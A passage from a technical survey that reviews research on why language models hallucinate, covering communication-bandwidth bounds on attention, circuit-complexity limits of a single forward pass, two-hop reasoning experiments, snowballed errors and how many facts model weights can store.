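Another objection is that the error bound averages over random functions. If f sends everyone to the same value, Faye hardly needs to say anything. Peng and colleagues point out that for other distributions, the denominator of the bound uses the entropy of f (the average number of bits needed to specify it) instead of n log n. If each person is equally likely to be a doctor or not, f has an entropy of n bits, and the 96-head layer can pass on enough bits for 198,144 people. Real facts tend to have a lot of structure,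 so the random case is close to the worst one.

The theorem also requires f to be in the prompt. Xavier has unlimited computing power, and the corresponding part of the layer, which combines the heads, can be any function. If f is the same in every prompt, as real people's birthplaces are, a designer can build the whole table into that part, and Faye has nothing to send. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to errors about facts that a model should know from training, such as ChatGPT's claim that Hillary Clinton was born in New York. At most, it could explain some of the hallucinations that contradict the prompt.

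To support their suspicion about deeper models, Peng and colleagues put six questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard before 21 January 2024. In one, they told the models that Aig is Bef's son and Caf is Aig's son, and asked whether Aig has grandchildren. All three models said yes, although the answer can't be determined from the prompt. Only one of the 18 printed answers is correct. But a shortage of bits can't explain these errors, because the questions involve three or four people and the models were allowed to reason step by step. Peng and colleagues fairly call the evidence anecdotal.

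### Several layers

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to any fixed number of layers without relying on unproven conjectures. Their task is a chain of L functions in which each takes the previous result as input, together with a part of the query. A transformer with L layers can't solve it if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/16^L),

where n is now the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a very small transformer can. The extra layer is there because the chain's starting value is in a different token from the query, like "Einstein" and the question mark, and the model has to fetch it first.

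The proof repeats the pigeonhole argument layer by layer. It relies on tokens in these models attending only to earlier tokens. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order, so the tokens that describe the last function to be applied come first and can't attend to the tokens that determine its input. After each layer, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible functions that have all sent the same messages to the rest of the prompt. If the set is still large enough after layer L, it contains two functions that require different answers, but the final token receives the same information for both. Part of the difficulty comes from this one-way attention, because about log L layers are enough in an encoder, a transformer whose tokens can also attend to later ones.

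This is a considerable mathematical advance, because earlier results of this kind covered only a single layer, but it is less useful for explaining actual errors. For two layers, the condition is Hdp ≤ n^(1/256). With the numbers from the table, Hdp is 196,608, so the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least about 10^1355 tokens. The result also doesn't support the view that composing two functions is hard for real models, since they have dozens of layers and the task needs two or three.

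Replacing attention may not help either. In *Limits of Deep Learning*, Zubić, Soldá and colleagues (2024) prove a parallel theorem for state-space models, which read the prompt one token at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. With a state of d numbers, Faye's part of the prompt affects the answer only through (d² + d)p bits, so the same formula for the error rate follows. This theorem also covers only one layer. Zubić and colleagues conjecture that adding a constant number of layers would not make longer chains of functions solvable.

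### Effective bandwidth

In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) suspect that trained models pass on far less information than their architecture allows. They call the amount a model passes on accurately its effective bandwidth. To work out which problems need high effective bandwidth, they define an abstract machine called a bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO.

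Cut a prompt anywhere into a first part (the prefix) and a second part (the suffix). An (a, b)-BAPO must produce the answer from:

- the whole suffix
- a bits that summarize the prefix, computed without seeing the suffix
- b tokens from the prefix, chosen by a rule that knows the suffix but looks at each prefix token separately.

It must succeed wherever the cut is. If the rule picks out more than b tokens, it must succeed with any b of them. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for prompts of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

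| Problem | Question | Bandwidth | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Which bit is at a given position? | (0, 1) is enough | Easy |
| Equality | Are two strings of bits the same? | (1, 1) is enough | Easy |
| Match2 | Does some number in a list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | (0, 1) is enough | Easy |
| Match3 | Do some two numbers in the list, added to the last one, give a multiple of m? | Grows with the list | Hard |
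| Majority | Are there more ones than zeros? | Grows; log n bits and no tokens are enough | Hard |
| Reachability | Is there a path between two points in a network? | Grows with the network | Hard |

In ordinary one-way communication, Index and Equality both require n bits, but a single well-chosen token makes them easy. For Equality, the rule can find one mismatched pair of bits, which is enough to show that the strings differ. This reverses the conclusion about Einstein's birthplace, which is essentially an Index problem, because a BAPO's rule can use the entire suffix, including Einstein's name, while the query in a single attention layer can't. Schnabel and colleagues justify the extra power by noting that the suffix tokens of a real transformer can share information over several layers.

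Composition falls between the two classes. The basic BAPO appears to have trouble with a closely related task, which is to find what followed a token the last time it occurred and sometimes to repeat that step. A version with several rounds of attention can do this task, but Majority, Match3 and Reachability remain hard for it.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 100 random examples of each problem at each length, without letting them reason in writing first. Most models did well on the easy problems at all lengths, though they had some trouble with Match2. On the hard problems accuracy was low or fell quickly, and at length 200 no model beat guessing. The pattern was similar on more realistic tasks, where the models were much better at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones (a form of Index) than at judging whether most reviews were positive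 (Majority). Two models that write long chains of thought, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well on the hard problems too when they could reason without limit, sometimes after more than 10,000 tokens.

These tests are much closer to practice than Theorem 1, but they probably don't reveal an expressive limit. To solve Majority for 200 bits, a model only has to carry forward the number of ones so far, which fits into eight bits. The layer in the worked example can pass almost 200,000 bits. If the models failed for lack of bandwidth, it was because training had left them using a tiny fraction of what they had. Schnabel and colleagues likewise present effective bandwidth as a way to capture the gap between what a transformer can represent and what it learns, and they don't know what causes it. They suggest that low bandwidth might even help models generalize.

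### Two-step questions without written reasoning

The most direct evidence on composition comes from asking models questions that require two lookups, called hops, and making them answer immediately. If the limits in this section caused ordinary errors, models should struggle when a prompt contains many facts.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) compares facts in the prompt with facts in memory, using DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their reasoning turned off. When the prompt gave a chain of facts under invented names, hidden among 16 decoy chains with the same relations, all three models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three hops. When the models had to recall real facts from training, they answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, even though they knew each individual fact.

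This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect from Theorem 1. The models did well when the facts were in the prompt, which is the theorem's setting, and badly when the facts were in the weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. This doesn't refute the theorem, because 17 short chains are far fewer than 14,350 facts, but it suggests that the errors people see on two-step questions have another cause.

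Models don't always succeed when the facts are in the prompt. On artificial graphs, the same three models were 99–100% accurate when asked for a node's direct neighbor, but only 9–40% accurate when the target was two hops away. Twelve other models, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern. The earlier test also involved two hops, so the number of hops alone can't explain the difference between the two tests.

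*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports even weaker results for models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt had seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that each give someone the same birth year as one of them, and a question. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Three pairs of facts can't exhaust the capacity of an attention layer. More heavily trained models do much better on *ImplicitHop*'s chains, which suggests that training is the bottleneck.

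Results on questions about real facts are hard to interpret because a model may have seen the answer to the whole question in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts, a model can answer without knowing the year. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training.

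In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoid the problem by training four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains of the form "Russ is married to Hay; Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. The models learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they had to answer the held-out two-hop questions without doing so, they did no better than chance.

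One possible explanation is that the second fact is stored in an earlier layer than the first, so the model has already passed that layer by the time it retrieves the first fact. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones. This didn't help, but putting both facts in the same training document or in the prompt did. The models could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, they often answered correctly when asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language. They couldn't have done this if they were generally unable to compose two functions in one pass.

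Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, identify a more specific cause in a small eight-layer transformer trained on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own during training, but it saw two-hop questions built from only some of them. It answered new two-hop questions well if the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training. If it hadn't, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

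By layer 5, the model had usually worked out the intermediate answer (Helen, in the earlier example), but the layers above had never learned to start from Helen and look up her profession. When the model learned "Helen is a doctor" as a single fact, the lower layers had already retrieved "doctor", so the upper layers only had to pass it on.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they trained only the upper layers further, on single facts in the internal form that the lower layers would produce. This greatly improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, without further training on two-hop questions. Second, they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that anything the lower layers learned was also available in the upper ones. This worked for all types of question.

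The first remedy changed only the weights, which shows that the same eight layers could have answered many of the questions all along. Most of the failure was therefore one of learnability.

*Think Fast* (2026) finds that the best models can reliably follow chains of up to five or six hops without writing anything down. In *ImplicitHop*'s test with invented names, Kimi's accuracy fell to 29% at six hops, and DeepSeek's and Nemotron's fell to chance. Limited bandwidth is unlikely to explain the failures on longer chains, since each hop still passes on just one name. A more likely explanation is that each hop depends on the result of the previous one, and a forward pass can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps.

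## How deep a computation one forward pass can carry out

Suppose a prompt lists who reports to whom in a large company, and the question is who is nine levels above Ana. Each lookup needs the result of the previous one, so a model that follows the chain one link per layer can't follow more links than it has layers, however wide the layers are.

Sometimes there is a shortcut. Suppose each fact occupies one token, and the facts come in an order that lets every token attend to the ones it needs. In the first layer, every person's token fetches the name of their manager's manager. In the second layer, it fetches the same information from the token of the person two levels up, which gives it the name of the person four levels up. The distance doubles with each layer, so ten layers cover 1,024 levels. The number of layers therefore limits only problems without such a shortcut, and complexity theory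 lets us state precisely the question of which problems those are.

### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least (or at most) some number k of its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is the number of steps the circuit must carry out one after another.

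Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one for each length. TC0 is the class of problems that such a family can solve when the circuits' size grows at most polynomially with the input length and their depth stays constant. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any length. Without that condition, somebody could build answers to the halting problem into the circuits.

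"Very little memory" here means logarithmic space, and the class of problems that programs can solve within it is called L. Such a program can reread its input any number of times, but its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A position in a prompt of a million tokens takes 20 bits, so the program can keep track of a few positions and counters but can't store a copy of the prompt. Every problem in TC0 is also in L, and every problem in L is in P, the class of problems that programs can solve in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P.

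Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. They assume that a transformer reading n tokens stores each value in a number of bits proportional to log n. Their proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer:

1. Each token's vector has at most c log n bits, for some constant c, so it has at most n^c possible values. A circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of such a vector by means of a lookup table.
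2. A table of this kind gives the unscaled attention weight between two tokens. Copies of the table handle all pairs of tokens at once.
3. Threshold gates add up the weights for each token, which takes some constant depth D.
4. Another set of tables multiplies each vector by its rescaled weight, and threshold gates add the results. This takes depth 3 + D.
5. A last table, again of depth 3, combines the heads and does the rest of the layer's work.

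Each layer thus adds 9 + 2D to the circuit's depth. The initial vectors add three more levels, so a transformer with ℓ layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)ℓ. A longer prompt makes this circuit wider but not deeper.

How much a forward pass can compute depends heavily on the assumed precision. With unlimited precision, one number could encode the whole prompt, and earlier theorists showed that such transformers can run any program. Logarithmic precision lets a token store the positions of a few other tokens but not everything they contain. Real models use a fixed number of bits, which is even more restrictive for long prompts. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision confines a pass to AC0, a class of constant-depth circuits without threshold gates, which can't determine whether most of the input bits are 1.

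The assumption is very generous for short prompts. With 16 bits per number, one of GPT-3's vectors has 196,608 bits. The logarithm of GPT-3's maximum prompt length, 2,048 tokens, is 11, so the constant c is about 17,900. A lookup table for one vector has 2^196,608 rows, and a theorem that allows circuits of this size rules out very little at this prompt length. Merrill and Sabharwal say their results don't rule out a practical transformer solving difficult problems when n is small.

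### Problems that outgrow a pass

Peng and colleagues give a simpler argument for the slightly weaker conclusion that a pass needs only logarithmic space. To compute one token's new vector, a program can loop over the prompt and keep running totals. The second layer depends on the results of the first, but storing them all would take too much memory, so the program recalculates each one when it is needed. Every further layer adds another nested loop. This is very slow, but the memory stays logarithmic.

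Their Theorem 3 lists problems that probably need more memory than that.

| Problem | Question | Out of reach for large prompts if |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Do the permitted steps lead from a start to a goal? | L ≠ NL |
| 2-SAT | Can conditions such as "Ann comes or Bob stays home", with two parts each, all hold together? | L ≠ NL |
| Horn-SAT | Can rules such as "if A and B, then C" all hold together? | L ≠ P |
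| Circuit evaluation | What does a given circuit output for given inputs? | L ≠ P |

NL is the class of problems that a program could solve in logarithmic space if it were allowed to guess. To find a route through a network of flights, it would remember only the current city and guess the next flight. If there is a route, some series of guesses finds it. A program that can't guess apparently has to remember which cities it has tried, and that list doesn't fit in its memory. Reachability and 2-SAT are among the hardest problems in NL, so a program that solved either in logarithmic space would prove that L = NL. Horn-SAT and circuit evaluation play the same part for P. (For Horn-SAT, Merrill and Sabharwal need only the weaker assumption that TC0 ≠ P.)

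The upper bound on a pass is proved, given the assumption about precision, but the claim that a pass cannot solve these four problems rests on conjectures that most theorists accept and nobody has proved. Even if the conjectures are true, the result applies only to prompts above some unknown length. Peng and colleagues describe such results as "mere warnings". They also note that logarithmic memory is enough for tasks whose steps form a chain no longer than about log N, where N is the prompt length. For a prompt of a million tokens, that is about 20 steps.

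### Multiplication and logic puzzles

Peng and colleagues believe that Theorem 3 largely explains the errors that Dziri, Lu and colleagues documented in *Faith and Fate* (2023). The tasks in that paper included multiplying numbers with several digits, solving logic puzzles such as Einstein's riddle, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two neighbors. The models' performance got worse quickly as the tasks required more consecutive steps.

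The theorem doesn't cover two of these tasks, multiplication and the neighbor problem. Multiplying numbers of a given length means evaluating one fixed circuit, whereas the theorem concerns arbitrary circuits. Long multiplication adds one shifted row per digit, and threshold circuits can add many numbers in constant depth, so multiplication is in TC0. The neighbor problem requires only two running totals, the best sum that includes the latest number and the best sum that doesn't, and for numbers of moderate size these fit in logarithmic memory. Logic puzzles fit the theorem better, because in their general form they are at least as hard as the problems in the table.

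Accuracy can also decline with depth simply because errors accumulate, an explanation that *Faith and Fate* develops mathematically. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The accuracy curve would look much the same whether the model was incapable of deeper computations or just unreliable at them.

Newer results also show that models struggle to answer at once, but they don't show that limited depth is the cause either. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested small Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school word problems. When forced to answer immediately, they got 1.5% right. The model with 3 billion parameters reached 14% after writing two steps of its solution, 27% after three, and 56% after the full solution. These problems take only a few steps of arithmetic, far too few for the theorem to apply.

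Graph coloring, in which connected points must get different colors, is a harder test. With three or more colors, it is among the hardest problems in NP. Yet *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) traces errors on it to features of the problem that the models made up. Reading a connection correctly from the prompt takes one lookup, so these errors seem to arise before the difficult computation of choosing colors.

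### Committing to an answer in the first token

An error in multiplication is a wrong answer, but people usually think of hallucination as something more elaborate, such as an invented source or event. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, describe how an expressive limit could lead there:

1. A question needs more consecutive steps than one pass can perform.
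2. The model nevertheless begins its answer with "Yes" or "No", so a single pass has to decide.
3. Some of these decisions are wrong.
4. The wrong word stays in the text, and the model continues with a justification, which has to be false.

GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and in a separate session GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. Zhang and colleagues call a false claim like this, which the model had the information to avoid, a snowballed hallucination.

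Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 questions of each of three types. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time. Whenever a model was wrong, they extracted the claim that supported its answer and asked the same model about that claim in a new session.

| Question | Correct answer | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false support recognized | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false support recognized |
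|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? | Always yes | 374 | 346 (93%) | 339 | 125 (37%) |
| Did any US senator from this state attend this college? | Always no | 435 | 323 (74%) | 153 | 98 (64%) |
| Is there a series of flights between these cities? | Always no | 442 | 417 (94%) | 410 | 396 (97%) |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt cut the average error rate from 83% to 4% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT. This drop would be expected if the questions needed more steps than a single pass allows.

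But the theorems don't show that one forward pass was too short for these questions. The flight questions all use the same network of 14 cities, with only the letters that name the cities changed. The network consists of two separate groups, and in each group a starting city has flights to two others, which have two onward flights each. No route has more than two flights, so a model can answer by finding the one city with a flight to the destination and checking whether the starting city has a flight to that city. This lookup takes two steps, whereas the theorem about reachability concerns networks that grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the limits hold only above a certain level of difficulty.

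The other questions are no better covered, because a lookup table could answer all of them. There are about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, and 600 combinations of a state and one of the twelve colleges. The argument about primes is also weak for large numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that primality testing is in P and that it would be in L if it were in TC0, but neither fact implies that it is outside TC0.

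The error rates suggest a cause besides a lack of depth. A model that can't work out the answer and guesses without bias would be wrong half the time, whereas GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time. Every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a habit of saying "No" about primes and "Yes" about flights is enough to produce such a result. The same habit would have given GPT-4 a high score on questions about composite numbers and connected cities.

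The experiment gives much better support to the last step, in which a wrong beginning leads to false claims that the model would otherwise reject. An expressive limit can't explain that step, since the model could also continue with "Actually, let me check". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is training, in which models learn to continue correct text and get few examples of recovering from their own mistakes. Sampling tokens more randomly didn't help. A later version of *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* adds Llama 2 and finds that beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once, doesn't help either.

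### Commitment in newer models

The closest retest uses the earlier question that asks for a politician born in New York City. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters such questions, each followed by a wrong answer the model itself had produced, such as Hillary Clinton, and let the model continue. They used only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about them separately. Llama 3.1 took back 26% of these answers, Olmo 2 13% and Qwen2.5 11%. When the question was to name a celebrity's child, the rates were between 1.5% and 15%.

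These questions require recall, not a long chain of steps, so models can get stuck on a false answer even when depth is not the limit. Yang and Jia could also control how often the models retracted answers. They derived a direction in the model's internal vectors from the difference between correct and incorrect answers in other datasets. When they shifted the vector at the end of an answer towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Shifting it the other way nearly eliminated retractions. Further training on examples of retraction also improved the models' behavior, so suitable weights exist and ordinary training had not produced them.

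The models' tendency to commit to an answer early also seems to come from training. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measures how strongly Qwen and Llama models commit to an answer with the first token. This measure rises from 0.31 to 0.57 as models trained to follow instructions get larger, but stays near 0.30 for the corresponding base models, which haven't had that training. If the architecture were responsible, the base models should show the same increase.

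*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studies longer answers by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. This ratio rose even though the bigger models made unsupported claims less often in both situations. After a supported claim, the rate of unsupported ones fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that after an unsupported claim it fell from about 80% to 50%. Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball mistakes faster is therefore true only of the ratio.

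An experiment in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that showing a model its own wrong answer and reasoning made it less likely to accept a correction. The answer appeared either as the model's own previous turn or as a quotation from another participant. A correct answer also protected the model against bad advice, regardless of whom the prompt credited with it. These results suggest that the resistance to correction comes from the wrong answer's presence in the text, and probably not from a tendency of the model to stay consistent with itself.

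Many recent models no longer answer with the first token. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that they often write other text before the answer, even when instructed or configured not to think. They can still commit too early. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models whose first step is wrong usually end with a wrong answer, and their ability to correct themselves is overstated. On puzzles with several valid solutions, however, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) finds that commitment to one solution builds up over much of the reasoning.

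### A fixed cost per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a bolder argument from limited computation, which has also reached the general press. It runs as follows:

1. To process N tokens, a model whose vectors have d numbers performs about N²d operations, whatever the text says.
2. Some tasks require more operations than that.
3. A model that receives such a task "will unavoidably hallucinate".
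4. Checking a solution is often at least as hard as finding it, so a second model can't reliably catch the error.

A forward pass performs the same number of operations on every input of a given length. Sikka and Sikka measured 109,243,372,873 operations for a small Llama model on every input of 17 tokens, whether the input was a request to explain renewable energy or to solve an equation. For any fixed number of operations, some tasks require more. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with substantially more time can solve problems that programs with less time can't.

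That theorem doesn't identify the tasks, and one of Sikka and Sikka's examples is badly chosen. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. But the prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². For n = 100, the task requires a million multiplications, while N² alone is at least 400 million. As n increases, the number of operations available grows faster than the number required. Counting operations is also the wrong way to judge what a single pass can compute, because the pass has to do them in a fixed number of consecutive steps. Evaluating a circuit takes very few operations, yet it is one of the problems that Theorem 3 rules out for a single pass.

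A more general objection is that the budget applies to one pass, and a model runs another pass for every token it writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers with a simplified form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P if they can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. Tasks that take n³ steps are in P, so the claim in step 3 is false for models that can write enough before answering.

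Sikka and Sikka reply that each pass of a reasoning model has the same limit, and that such models are allowed far too few tokens for many tasks. The limit on each pass is not a serious problem, since a long computation can consist of very simple steps. The limit on tokens is a stronger objection. Their example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. No current model will reliably write them all out, but neither would a person with a pencil, and both could say so instead of making up the rest. Sikka and Sikka don't consider abstention, and they count an answer that is correct by accident as a hallucination.

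Their argument about checking depends on a special case. They ask whether a model can verify that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, which is hard because brute force means comparing it with roughly 10^17 others. But checking that the route is shorter than 500 kilometers only requires adding 20 distances, even though finding such a route may be very hard. A proposed solution to a logic puzzle is likewise easy to check against the clues. Even for matrix multiplication, checking takes less computation than solving. A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s multiplies both sides of the claimed equation AB = C by a random vector and compares the results. This takes about n² operations for n × n matrices and detects errors with high probability after a few repetitions.

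The snowballing experiment provides direct evidence of this. Establishing that 9677 is prime requires ruling out many possible factors, but rejecting 13 × 745 as a factorization takes one multiplication. GPT-4 called three quarters of the primes composite. It then rejected 93% of its own false factorizations, so a second model could have caught most of those errors.

An opinion piece in the Financial Express defends Sikka and Sikka against the objection that models can use tools. It argues that a calculator helps only if the model calls it, and that a model that fails to detect its own limit may not do so. This can happen, but the theorem doesn't make it inevitable. Recognizing that a prompt asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers is much easier than computing the product.

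## How many facts a model can store and which outputs it can produce

Answering a question about Adam Kalai's birthday takes almost no computation. The model only has to retrieve the date from its weights, if the date is there, and the same is true of birthplaces, book titles and most citations. The limit that matters for such questions is storage capacity, the number of bits of factual information the weights can hold.

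### Facts in a table of weights

A table of weights can work as an associative memory, which takes one half of a stored pair and returns the other half. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove how much such a memory holds. Take countries and their capitals. Every country x gets a random vector e(x) of length 1, made up of d numbers, and every capital y gets a random vector u(y). The memory is a d × d table W, the sum over all countries of

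u(capital of x) × e(x)ᵀ,

where each term is itself a table that multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other.

Looking up France means multiplying W by France's vector and scoring each capital by how well its vector matches the result. Paris scores about 1 because of the France term. The other terms add noise because random vectors with many numbers are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular. With N facts, the noise in a score is typically about √N / d.

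If d is 1,000 and the table holds 10,000 facts, the noise is about 0.1. The highest-scoring of the 10,000 wrong answers then scores about 0.4, which is still below the score for Paris. With a million facts, the noise is as large as the signal, and some wrong answer nearly always scores higher than the right one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the table can therefore store roughly as many facts as it has weights, which is d².

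An overloaded memory of this kind returns another country's capital because the set-up always returns an answer. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) draws the same comparison for a different type of memory, in which stored facts can interfere and create a plausible "memory" that matches none of them.

Nichani and colleagues build a one-layer transformer from these parts. Its prompt contains a subject (France) and a relation (capital) among irrelevant tokens. Some attention heads pick out "France" and add up the vectors of all the answers that involve France. Others pick out "capital" and add up the vectors of all the capitals. Only Paris is in both sums, so it gets the highest score. When Nichani and colleagues trained such models, the number of facts they could store grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

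They also followed a simplified model through training and found a stage they call hallucination. In one run with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 possible answers per relation, the model first learned which answers go with each relation while still ignoring the subject. Asked for the capital of France, a model at this stage spreads its probability over all the capitals. The theorem assumes far more subjects than relations, so each relation appears in training much more often than any one subject. Its weights therefore grow faster, and the model learns it first.

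Nichani and colleagues prove that the simplified model eventually leaves this stage and makes no errors. Weights that give the right answer existed all along, so the errors during this stage come from unfinished training. A real model might stay at this stage for subjects that appear rarely or only once in its training data, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Bits per parameter

The only certain limit on storage is the number of bits in the weights, usually 16 per parameter. Nichani and colleagues prove that a model with B bits can fully store at most about B / log M unrelated facts if each has M equally likely answers. Training might leave a model far below this limit, so researchers have measured how much models store in practice.

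Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each biography gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determines the place of work, and a program picks the other details at random, so each person has about 47 bits of information in addition to the name. They used each model's remaining errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes reached about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when it presented each fact 100 times.

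Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that each string contains exactly 704 bits and there are no patterns to learn. They measured how much the trained model shortened each string's description and added up the reductions. As they enlarged the dataset, the total rose and then levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

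A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 2 bits per parameter can hold 16 billion bits. If each fact takes 40 bits, enough to pick one answer out of a trillion, the model can hold 400 million facts.

| Bits per parameter | Basis | 40-bit facts in 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations per fact | 200 million |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations per fact | 400 million |
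| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, random strings | 720 million |
| 16 | Every bit of a 16-bit weight | 3.2 billion |

Many facts take fewer bits to store than this. A birth date in the invented biographies takes 16 bits, including the year. A model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

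Work from 2026 gives a wider range of values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on its own small transformers and measured 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained models at five levels of precision on 2.25 bits of facts per parameter, which was more than they could store. In some runs, the amount stored collapsed and then fluctuated between low and partial levels.

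These figures describe what training achieves, so they are closer to measuring learnability than an expressive limit. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk and presented each useful fact 100 times. The models stored 20 times less useful knowledge, but only two times less when a special token was placed in front of the useful text. This tenfold gain can't come from a change in how much the weights can hold, because the token only labels the text.

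### What a full memory returns

Suppose you have to remember many people's birthdays, without the year, and all 366 dates are equally likely. A complete date takes 8.5 bits. If you have only 3.6 bits per person, you could remember just the month. You would then accept every true birthday someone suggests, along with about 30 false dates per person. Alternatively, you could remember the complete date for 42% of the people and say "I don't know" about the others.

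Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a common way of measuring error favors something like the first option. Their model gives each plausible claim a score x between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be true. The penalty is −ln x for a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. They assume that facts are random and that true claims are very rare among plausible ones. The best use of a limited memory is then to give every true claim the same high score, give a fraction q of the false claims exactly that score too, and give all other false claims a score of 0. The fraction depends only on the memory available:

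bits per fact = log₂(1/q).

With 3.6 bits, q is about 1/12, which matches the 30 false dates out of 365. No cut-off on the score can remove these errors without also removing every true claim. Forgetting facts is a bad strategy here because the model cannot distinguish a forgotten fact from other claims, nearly all of which are false. The forgotten fact would get a score near 0, and the penalty −ln x has no upper limit.

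Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers to recognize 15,145 random strings, and some false strings scored as high as the true ones. The models used roughly 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. When Guo and Li put more weight on recognizing true strings, the models accepted more false ones.

They also conclude that a system that only accepts or rejects claims can't avoid every false claim unless it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. This result assumes that the number of plausible claims grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out abstention as a remedy when the number is fixed. There are only 366 possible birthdays, for example, so complete accuracy takes 8.5 bits of memory for each person the system answers about. A system whose memory is full can therefore answer some questions correctly and abstain from the rest. Whether training produces such a system depends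 on the penalties.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) makes a more cautious claim than Guo and Li's title does. It separates facts that a finite memory has distorted from facts missing from the training data, and calls compression "not a complete theory of hallucination".

### Missing facts and facts that models fail to recall

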